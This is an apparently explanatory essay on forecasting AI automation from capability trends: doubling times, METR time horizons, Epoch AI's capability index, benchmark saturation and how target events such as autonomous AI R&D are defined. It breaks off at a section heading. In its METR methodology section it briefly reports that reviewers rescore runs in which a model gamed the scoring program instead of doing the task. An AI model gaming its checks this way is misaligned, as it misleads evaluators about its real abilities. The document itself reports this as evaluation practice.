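# Forecasting automation from AI capability trends: how to extend trend lines and combine them

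## What is being forecast, and the basic terms

Forecasts of AI automation estimate when AI systems will be able to do work that people do now. Many extend a trend. The forecaster collects measurements of how well the best systems did in past years, fits a line to them, and extends the line until it reaches the level of performance that the work is thought to require. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide what that level should be and whether the trend will hold until then.

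A small forecast of this kind concerns the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes with a success rate of about 50%. The highest estimate for any system was about 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, thinks it is not unreasonable to expect about 100 hours by the end of 2026. She gives a quantity, a level and a date, so someone can check the forecast in January 2027 if METR has long enough tasks to test with.

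Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, cites her estimate in *Automating AI Research*, an essay of May 2026, on the way to a much bigger forecast. He gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI systems will be able to carry out AI R&D, the research and engineering work that produces new AI systems, with no people involved. No single chart leads to that event. Clark gets there by laying many results side by side and judging where they point. Going from charts to a probability like his takes several steps:

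1. Define the event, closely enough that two people with the same facts in 2029 would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Choose the trend series (repeated measurements of one quantity over time) that bear on it.
3. Fit a curve to each series and extend it.
4. Check the drivers, meaning the causes of the trend, such as computing power, money and research effort. They may not keep growing.
5. Combine the series, which will seldom agree on a date.
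6. Correct for the difference between tests and real work.
7. State a probability for a given date.
8. Score the forecast when the date arrives, and update.

### Benchmarks, scales and doubling times

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench, for instance, uses real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and a system's score is the share it solves. Clark reports that the best system solved about 2% when the benchmark came out in late 2023, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solves 93.9%. He calls the benchmark effectively saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that researchers can no longer use it to distinguish between them.

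Saturation usually sets in below 100%, because benchmarks contain mistakes. In the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, about 6% of the labels are wrong or ambiguous, and a system could only get full marks by matching the errors. So when a line on a benchmark chart flattens near the top, it is more likely that the test can no longer measure improvement than that AI has stopped improving.

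METR's measure, the time horizon, has no built-in top score. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In Clark's list it was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. It therefore grew by a similar factor each year, about 8, then 10, then 9. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal multiplication, so the distance from 4 to 40 is the same as the distance from 40 to 400, and the four points lie close to a straight line. On an ordinary chart, the first three points would lie near the bottom and the fourth far above them, which would make the last year look like a sudden change.

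A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth: the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The handiest way to state the speed is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. With a doubling time in hand, one formula gives the wait until any target:

time to target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present value)

The base-2 logarithm of a ratio gives the number of doublings. If the present time horizon is 12 hours and the target is 96 hours, the ratio is 8, or 2 × 2 × 2, so the target is three doublings away. That takes 21 months at a doubling time of 7 months, and 10.5 months at a doubling time of 3.5 months.

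*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reports both doubling times from METR's early data. The time horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025 and about every 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though the second figure is based on few data points. The formula can also be used to calculate the doubling time that a forecast assumes. Claude Opus 4.6, the 12-hour model, came out in February 2026. To reach Cotra's 100 hours by the end of December, the time horizon has to double about every 3.5 months, so her forecast depends on the faster pace continuing.

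An error in the target shifts the forecast date less than its size might suggest, because doubling the target adds only one doubling time to the wait. But targets can be uncertain by far more than a factor of two. When Lifland estimated what time horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to a system that outdoes an AI company's best engineers at coding, his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, or nearly 14 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling (the two forecasters' middle estimate), that range spans a little over five years in the forecast date, not counting uncertainty about the trend itself.

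The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant. It also works only for quantities that can keep doubling, which rules out percentages, since a benchmark score of 60% can't double when the maximum is 100%.

### A passed test, an automated job, an adopted system

Here, capability means that an AI system can do a task in a test, automation means that it can do a whole job, and adoption means that organisations have handed the job over to it. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the next, though people often confuse the three.

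GDPval is an example of the first gap. OpenAI built this benchmark from realistic tasks across many occupations in the US economy, with help from hundreds of experts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Part of the reason may be that a job can depend on getting many linked tasks right. If a job has twenty linked tasks and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all twenty right only 36% of the time, assuming the failures are independent and nobody fixes them.

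Adoption can also come before automation. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. Yet people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI was therefore using agents heavily in research that it had not automated. These are the company's own measurements, and it calls them preliminary.

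The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes slightly different stages: the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workflows, and the start of measurable effects on society. Language models largely drafted the report, and human researchers checked it. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The delay may be shorter for AI, since companies can distribute software almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do almost everything people can) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

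### Comparing the target events

Sarma and colleagues think that differing definitions account for much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about dates. A definition can shift even within one piece of writing. At the start of Clark's essay, the event is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". At the end, it is a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". The second wording is stricter in that "is able to" leaves less room for opinion than "could plausibly", but looser in that training a model can mean running a recipe that people worked out earlier, whereas building one suggests working out the recipe too. Neither wording requires the successor to be better than the system that made it, or limits the cost. A forecaster has to settle these points before agreeing or disagreeing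 with Clark's 60%.

Lifland and Jurkovic defined their target, the superhuman coder, much more exactly. Their forecast supported *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. With 5% of its computing budget, a company that owns a superhuman coder could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition does not require the system to choose which experiments to run.

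The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, now uses an easier main milestone. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), an automated coder has to replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company, but it does not have to be 30 times faster or more numerous. The working test is whether such systems, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, would get as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it more plainly: the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group kept that test in August 2026. The test only compares two losses, so a company could pass it without laying anyone off and while its engineers were still useful.

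OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first described it in October 2025 as "a legitimate AI researcher". Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI's own text of September 2026 includes human supervision, which Clark's event excludes. OpenAI could therefore meet its goal on time, by its own account, even if Clark's forecast fails.

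*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), uses the broadest definition. FRI surveys a standing panel of experts and asks whether most of the panel will come to agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on the market and outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Target event | Wording | Conditions on cost and speed | Human help and scope |
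|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, opening | "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" | None | No human involvement; AI R&D only |
| Clark, closing | "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself" | None | Autonomous; must be a frontier model |
| Superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic | "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does" | 30 times the agents, 30 times the speed, 5% of computing budget | Coding only; people may choose the experiments |
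| Automated coder, AI Futures Project | "can fully automate an AGI project's coding work" | Output of the human coders without AI, on 5% of computing power | Coding only; people may choose the experiments |
| Automated AI researcher, OpenAI | "can work under human supervision" | None | Supervision allowed; deep learning and alignment research |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee" | At most 5 times the cost of human labour | Every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its non-physical tasks |

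Adding a condition to an event can never make it happen earlier, and usually makes it happen later. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a system that can do month-long software projects with clear instructions and automatic tests, and estimated how many more months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each extra requirement would take. Removing the tests and leaving only a vague description of the goal added 6 months in Lifland's median estimate and 3 in Jurkovic's, while professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated 18. For the 30-fold cost and speed requirement, the estimates were about 7, 6 and 13.5 months respectively. All of these are largely guesses, and Lifland's 80% interval for cost and speed ran from 1 month to 48. By these estimates, adding a requirement such as "faster and cheaper" can delay an event by half a year or more.

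Reliability works in a similar way. Lifland and Jurkovic note that over 2019–2025 the time horizon at 80% success doubled about as fast as the one at 50%, every 7.5 months compared with every 7. The two trends have nearly the same slope on a logarithmic scale and stay about the same distance apart, so requiring the higher success rate delays reaching a given horizon by a roughly fixed time. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, the delay is two doublings, or about 15 months.

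The word "every" probably delays the FRI event more than any other part of its definition. If AI outperforms strong professionals in 99 out of 100 office occupations, the event still has not happened, because it requires AI to do so in the last one too. That alone is a good reason not to compare the FRI panel's dates with Clark's as if they were forecasts of the same event.

Wording can also change forecast dates in ways that logic doesn't explain. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which both the AI Futures Project and Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. If machines can outperform people at every task, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do for another 69 years. Sarma and colleagues take the later date to include economic deployment, but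 "automatable" refers to what machines could do, whether or not anyone has deployed them. More likely, many respondents hadn't thought the question through.

Definitions also can't be ranked neatly from easy to hard. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, criticizes the definition of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus on these grounds. The definition includes robotics, so AI might be able to do remote office work or help with research before meeting it. It leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, so a system might also meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

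### Starting from today's abilities, or from trends and causes

Once the event is fixed, a forecaster has to choose where to start. One option is to ask which jobs consist of things AI can do today, but AI keeps gaining new kinds of abilities. Ege Erdil's essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), collects examples. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne reasoned that a computer can only do what a programmer can write rules for, so problems with clear specifications would be automated first. That was a fair description of software in 2013, but over the next decade deep learning produced systems that learn from data, and language models now do many tasks for which nobody wrote the rules.

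Erdil finds the same mistake in later work. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and 23% of those would be worth automating. That leaves 4.6% of tasks, with a cost saving of around 15% on each. Erdil accepts this calculation as reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he objects that ten years of progress will bring abilities the calculation leaves out altogether.

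His alternative is to reason from causes: how much computing power the human brain uses, how much training data a task offers, and how hard the right algorithm is to find. For instance, he assumes that discovering algorithms as good as the brain's will take somewhere between the computation the field has already used and an upper limit based on evolution, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. If the total computation used rises a thousandfold by 2030, this gives about a 20% chance of success, which he halves because the model may be wrong. The figure depends heavily on the "equally likely" assumption, and there is no strong evidence for or against it. Forecasts from causes have also been wrong. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned from the brain's computing power and expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010.

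Extending a trend line differs from judging by a snapshot of present ability, though Erdil groups the two together. Frey and Osborne had no trend line and treated the limits of one year's technology as permanent, whereas someone who extends a trend at least expects change. Erdil himself thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. It fails where scores are still near zero, because there is no slope to extend. The event Clark forecasts involves both kinds of task. Coding has years of measurements behind it, but there is very little to plot for original research ideas. Clark says he doesn't expect full automation in 2027 because AI has not yet produced such ideas.

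## Benchmark scores and how they are joined into one index

It is easy to fit a trend line to benchmark scores because AI companies and independent testers publish new ones with every major release. But percentage scores are poorly suited to trend lines because they cannot exceed 100%, depend on how hard the tasks are, and change fastest when a model is about halfway up the scale.

A logistic curve describes this behaviour well. It is an S-shaped curve that turns capability, which can be any number, into a score between 0% and 100%:

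score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

Suppose a company releases three models a year apart, with capabilities of 0, 2 and 4, and runs each on a test of difficulty 0. The scores are 50%, 88% and 98%. Each model improves on the last by the same amount, but the first improvement adds 38 percentage points to the score and the second adds only 10. A straight line through the first two scores predicts 126% for the third model, and someone who sees all three scores will probably think progress is slowing. On a test of difficulty 4, the same models score 2%, 12% and 50%, and progress seems to be speeding up.

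A forecaster can undo the distortion by running the formula backwards. The odds of success are the score divided by 100% minus the score, so a score of 88% gives odds of 88 to 12. The natural logarithm of the odds equals capability minus difficulty, so scores of 50%, 88% and 98% convert to roughly 0, 2 and 4. The conversion becomes unreliable near the ends of the scale. Moving from 98% to 99% takes only one more correct answer in a hundred, but it raises estimated capability by 0.7 units, about a third of a year's progress in the example.

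FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, shows how quickly a series can end. Its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at the time scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

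The two scores also come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and that the new Tier 4 has 43 problems. The corrections may account for some of the rise, but they can't explain much of a jump of more than 90 points. In a series that gains five points a year, though, a correction like this could create a trend or hide one. The safe way to compare scores is to rerun the old models on the new set.

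Some benchmarks take longer to saturate. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, gives the example of GPQA, a set of science questions that experts wrote and tested on each other. It dates from late 2023, and he argues that it didn't really saturate until two years later. Even two years of scores is a short series for a forecast that has to reach the end of 2028.

### How shared models link different tests

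Many short series can do the work of a long one if someone puts them on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way to do this. Three of the five worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. Their equation is the logistic curve again, with one more quantity in it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a low slope, since models solve the easy tasks early and the hard ones much later.

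Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, and most models have results on only some of the benchmarks. The links come from models with results on several. Take three invented models, P, Q and R, and two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | no result (the equation predicts 2%) | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 12% | 2 |
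| R | no result (the equation predicts 98%) | 50% | 4 |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, P's score of 50% puts its capability at 0, and Q's 88% puts its capability at 2. Q scores only 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above Q's capability, at 4. R scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 4. P and R have no benchmark in common, but Q's scores on both benchmarks put them on the same scale, with R 4 units ahead of P.

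The example assumes the slopes are known, but in practice they aren't. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, Q's score of 12% would put the benchmark's difficulty at 3, and R's capability would drop from 4 to 3. These four scores aren't enough to determine the slope. Estimating it requires more models with middling scores on the hard benchmark, and few models have such scores on the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

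With real data, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the scores. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks and 179 models, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They had 1,324 scores, so about four fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark were empty.
2. Start from a crude guess, in which every capability and difficulty is 0 and every slope is 1.
3. Calculate the score that the equation gives for each pair, compare it with the actual score, and adjust all the numbers together until the squared errors are as small as possible. A mild penalty on large values keeps the estimates from running away where data are thin.
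4. Fix the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. So the researchers chose one benchmark, an older common-sense test called WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

This leaves 253 unknown numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each. The fitted equation accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

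When Ho and colleagues plotted the estimated capability of each record-setting model against its release date, the points rose roughly in a straight line, even though the fit uses neither release dates nor computing power. This is a good reason to take the method seriously, because an arbitrary mixture of tests could easily have produced an irregular pattern.

### The index and its trend

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A capability index gives each model one number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. This one uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum.

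Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the index changed to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026. This model gives a range of plausible values for each number, whereas the older method gave only one best fit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the two AI models that define the scale have no uncertainty range, and that the range for any other AI model describes its position relative to those two.

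Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts this acceleration at 90% and compares it with a smaller, later acceleration in METR's time horizon. More recently, Epoch AI found a steady improvement of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year.

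| Series | Slower pace, per year | Faster pace, per year | Difference | Dated to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, data since 2023 | 0.35 units | 0.69 units | 95% | April 2024 |
| Ho and colleagues, older data included | not given | not given | about 70% | mid-2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, data since December 2021 | about 8 points | about 15 points | 90% | April 2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, models without and with reasoning | 6 points | 14 points | about 130% | September 2024 |
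| METR time horizon, as Epoch AI reports it | not given | not given | 40% | October 2024 |

Ho and colleagues also extended their own trend line. Over the whole period since 2023, the best capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Three more years at that pace, from October 2025 to October 2028, add 1.65 units, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. They translate the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30. Their formula gives that figure only if a week has 168 hours. That equals about 70 working weeks of 40 hours, so reading "17 weeks" as four months of someone's job underestimates the forecast by a factor of four.

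The researchers call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. It also depends on the starting date of the data. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the pace to 0.42 units a year and the projected capability for 2028 from about 4.5 to 3.8. A line fitted only to data through September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They chose that date as close to a worst case because reasoning models arrived just then.

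In its first year, the forecast has been slightly too low. Judging by the paper's scores for the two models that define the index's scale, 0.55 units is about 13 index points, which puts the forecast line at roughly 164 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

A difference of three points means little, however, because the estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about half a year of progress at 14 points a year. The estimates are imprecise partly because benchmarks measure badly near their limits. In the toy model of *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 fixes a model's index value to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% fixes it only to within 4. This is because the steepness of the logistic curve is proportional to the score times one minus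 the score, which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. The same error in the score therefore produces an error in estimated capability about five times as large at 95%.

### What a point is worth

Some critics reject charts like these because of what they call the Y-axis problem. Unlike an hour or a dollar, a benchmark point isn't the same size everywhere on the axis, because the test's designers decided how many tasks of each kind to include. If 60 of a benchmark's 300 problems depend on one technique, a model that learns that technique gains 20 percentage points at once. On this view, benchmark scores can roughly rank models and show when one passes a milestone, but nobody should interpret the slope of the line or extend it. Combining many benchmarks may not help, because distortions they share won't cancel out.

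If the index's equation is right, gaining a given number of points always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks). As the index rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Those ten points multiply the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by a little over 2 on WeirdML.

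Epoch AI compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. It describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

The linearity comes from the convention used to express capability. We can replace every capability and difficulty in the first example with e raised to that number, and call the new capabilities strengths. The capabilities 0, 2 and 4 become strengths of 1, 7.4 and 54.6, the difficulty of 0 becomes 1, and the equation becomes strength ÷ (strength + difficulty). It gives the same scores as before, 50%, 88% and 98%, but the models' improvement is now exponential. No benchmark result could show which description is right, so nobody can conclude from the index alone that AI capability grows linearly.

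Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1 unit, yet many users found the later step more disappointing. The researchers suggest that this is because users had seen many intermediate models before GPT-5 arrived, and because the estimate for GPT-3 rests on sparse data. Both explanations are plausible, but they leave open whether equal gains on the scale are equally impressive.

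Forecasters can extend the index's trend line despite the Y-axis critique, provided the line stays straight in the units they have chosen. Anyone can check this as new models come out, and the line has stayed fairly straight since late 2024. The units matter much more when forecasters set a target for the line to reach. Nobody knows what index value a system needs before it can carry out AI R&D without people, and Epoch AI itself says that absolute values are meaningless. Forecasters who use the index to estimate the pace of progress therefore need another source for the target.

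### Skills that one number leaves out

Using one number per model also assumes that models which are better at one thing are better at everything. Ho and colleagues say this is false, and their prediction errors show where it fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found that two numbers capture most of the variation. One is close to the index, and the other, which he named "Claudiness", reflects a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

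These differences matter when the forecast concerns a particular kind of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September 2026 and led on mathematics benchmarks, but not on software engineering. Someone using the index to forecast automated coding would have identified the wrong leading model, and might also have got the slope of the trend wrong.

Epoch AI addresses this by publishing separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* goes further and splits the index into four skills. The post also adds scores for human test-takers, which create another problem for a single axis. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so one difficulty number can't be right for both. It would therefore be a mistake to mark "human level" on the ordinary index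 and wait for the trend line to cross it.

Every version of the index also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, includes few benchmarks that resemble real jobs, and leaves out speed and price. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its index. None of the six met the standard it expects of employees.

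The best argument for the single index is that it predicts well despite these problems. Ho and colleagues checked it against METR's time horizons, which measure something different and come from different tests. They fitted a line between the two on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same check, the median was 62%. For anyone who wants one broad measure of pace, the index is therefore usually a better choice than any single benchmark in it, though the index and the time horizons both draw heavily on coding and reasoning tasks.

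### Whether the 2024 acceleration is real

The projected score depends heavily on whether the faster pace continues. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, a line that rises 14 points a year reaches about 200 by the end of 2028, and one that rises 8 points a year reaches about 186. The difference of about 14 points equals a year of progress at the faster pace.

The statistical evidence from the index alone is weaker than the figure of 90% suggests. Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break, with the date of the break left open. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was more than twice the earlier one. In the real data it was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the threshold. In tests on artificial data, the procedure detected a true doubling of pace within two or three months when the data were moderately noisy.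 But it also reported false accelerations in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curve shapes to the earlier part of each of four series and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. On three of the series (the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted better than a single straight line. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the other. On the fourth series, from WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

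Three of the four series show acceleration, but they overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The mathematics score includes FrontierMath and two other tests that also feed the index. All three series consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, whose answers a computer can check. Companies can train models very effectively on such tasks, and researchers can easily turn them into benchmarks. Benchmark builders also aim for tasks just beyond the best current models, so the choice of tests depends on what models can already do. If progress sped up only on checkable tasks, the index could wrongly suggest that it sped up in general. WeirdML, the fourth series, is consistent with this explanation, since it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for much. However, it has only about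 a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to show a change of pace clearly.

The choice of scale could also produce an acceleration. Stretching the axis in the right places can straighten any series that keeps rising, so a break in 2024 is always relative to some scale. This is probably not the whole explanation here, because Ho and colleagues set their scale without using dates, and METR's series, which is measured in minutes of human work, a natural unit, accelerates in the same year. The change is smaller in METR's series, however, at 40% compared with 90% in Epoch AI's.

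Two checks ease some worries about the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random a hundred times and refitted everything. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also tested whether companies inflate the trend by training for well-known benchmarks. Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies advertise than on those they don't, which is two or three months of progress. A gap of that size could easily be chance, but the comparison covered only 19 benchmarks, so it can't rule out a modest effect. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for well-known benchmarks more than other developers do.

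The set of benchmarks in the index also keeps changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven benchmarks were newly added, and each addition can slightly change the scores of models that nobody has retested. A forecaster should therefore take all the points for a trend line from one edition of the index.

The trend also depends on which models are included. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether research at Anthropic has accelerated. According to Globaia, the assessment's benchmark trend uses Anthropic's own version of the index. METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

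The evidence for a real acceleration is good in programming and mathematics but thin across all skills. This partly supports Clark's forecast, because so much of AI R&D is programming, but the rate of 14 points a year may be a poor measure of progress towards original research ideas.

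## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon appeals to forecasters mainly because most people have some idea of what a skilled person gets done in an hour, whereas nobody knows what an index value of 167 means in practice. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure to help explain why AI systems were clearly improving fast yet couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. METR's explanation was that AI agents have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than carrying out single steps. If so, they should fail more often on longer tasks. On METR's tasks, the time that human experts need does strongly predict whether a model succeeds.

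### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. The tasks in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal and a result that a program can check. METR pays professionals in those fields to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking the task for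 faults.

A task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour. METR means something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that nobody could have understood before.

METR then runs the model six times on each task. The model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes back the results. METR chooses the scaffold beforehand using a small, separate set of tasks. Each run has limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Afterwards, reviewers check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary. All this usually takes at least one or two weeks per model.

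METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. It is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability index, except that the difficulty of a task is now the logarithm of the time people need for it:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR knows t for every task and whether each run succeeded, so it chooses the h and β that best fit those results. The fitted curve crosses 50% where t equals h.

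For example, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the first and 4 to 1 at the second, and the two lengths are 3.4 doublings apart, so β is about 0.41 and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

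| Time a skilled person needs | Success rate on the fitted curve, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. A model with a time horizon of almost five hours should still fail nearly 30% of one-hour tasks and complete a third of tasks that take a person two working days.

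The 50% success rate also averages over tasks that differ greatly in difficulty for the model. In METR's analysis of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, which has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with some failures but not with many others.

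The time horizon measures only how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to be the time an AI agent can work without help. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

To get a trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons of record-setting models:

log2 h = a + b × release date

The slope b is the number of doublings per year, and 1 ÷ b is the doubling time in years. Two models are enough for a rough check. On the tasks METR used in January 2026, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. METR's line over the same period gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, because it is also fitted to the models in between and doesn't have to pass through the first and last points.

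### The series since 2019

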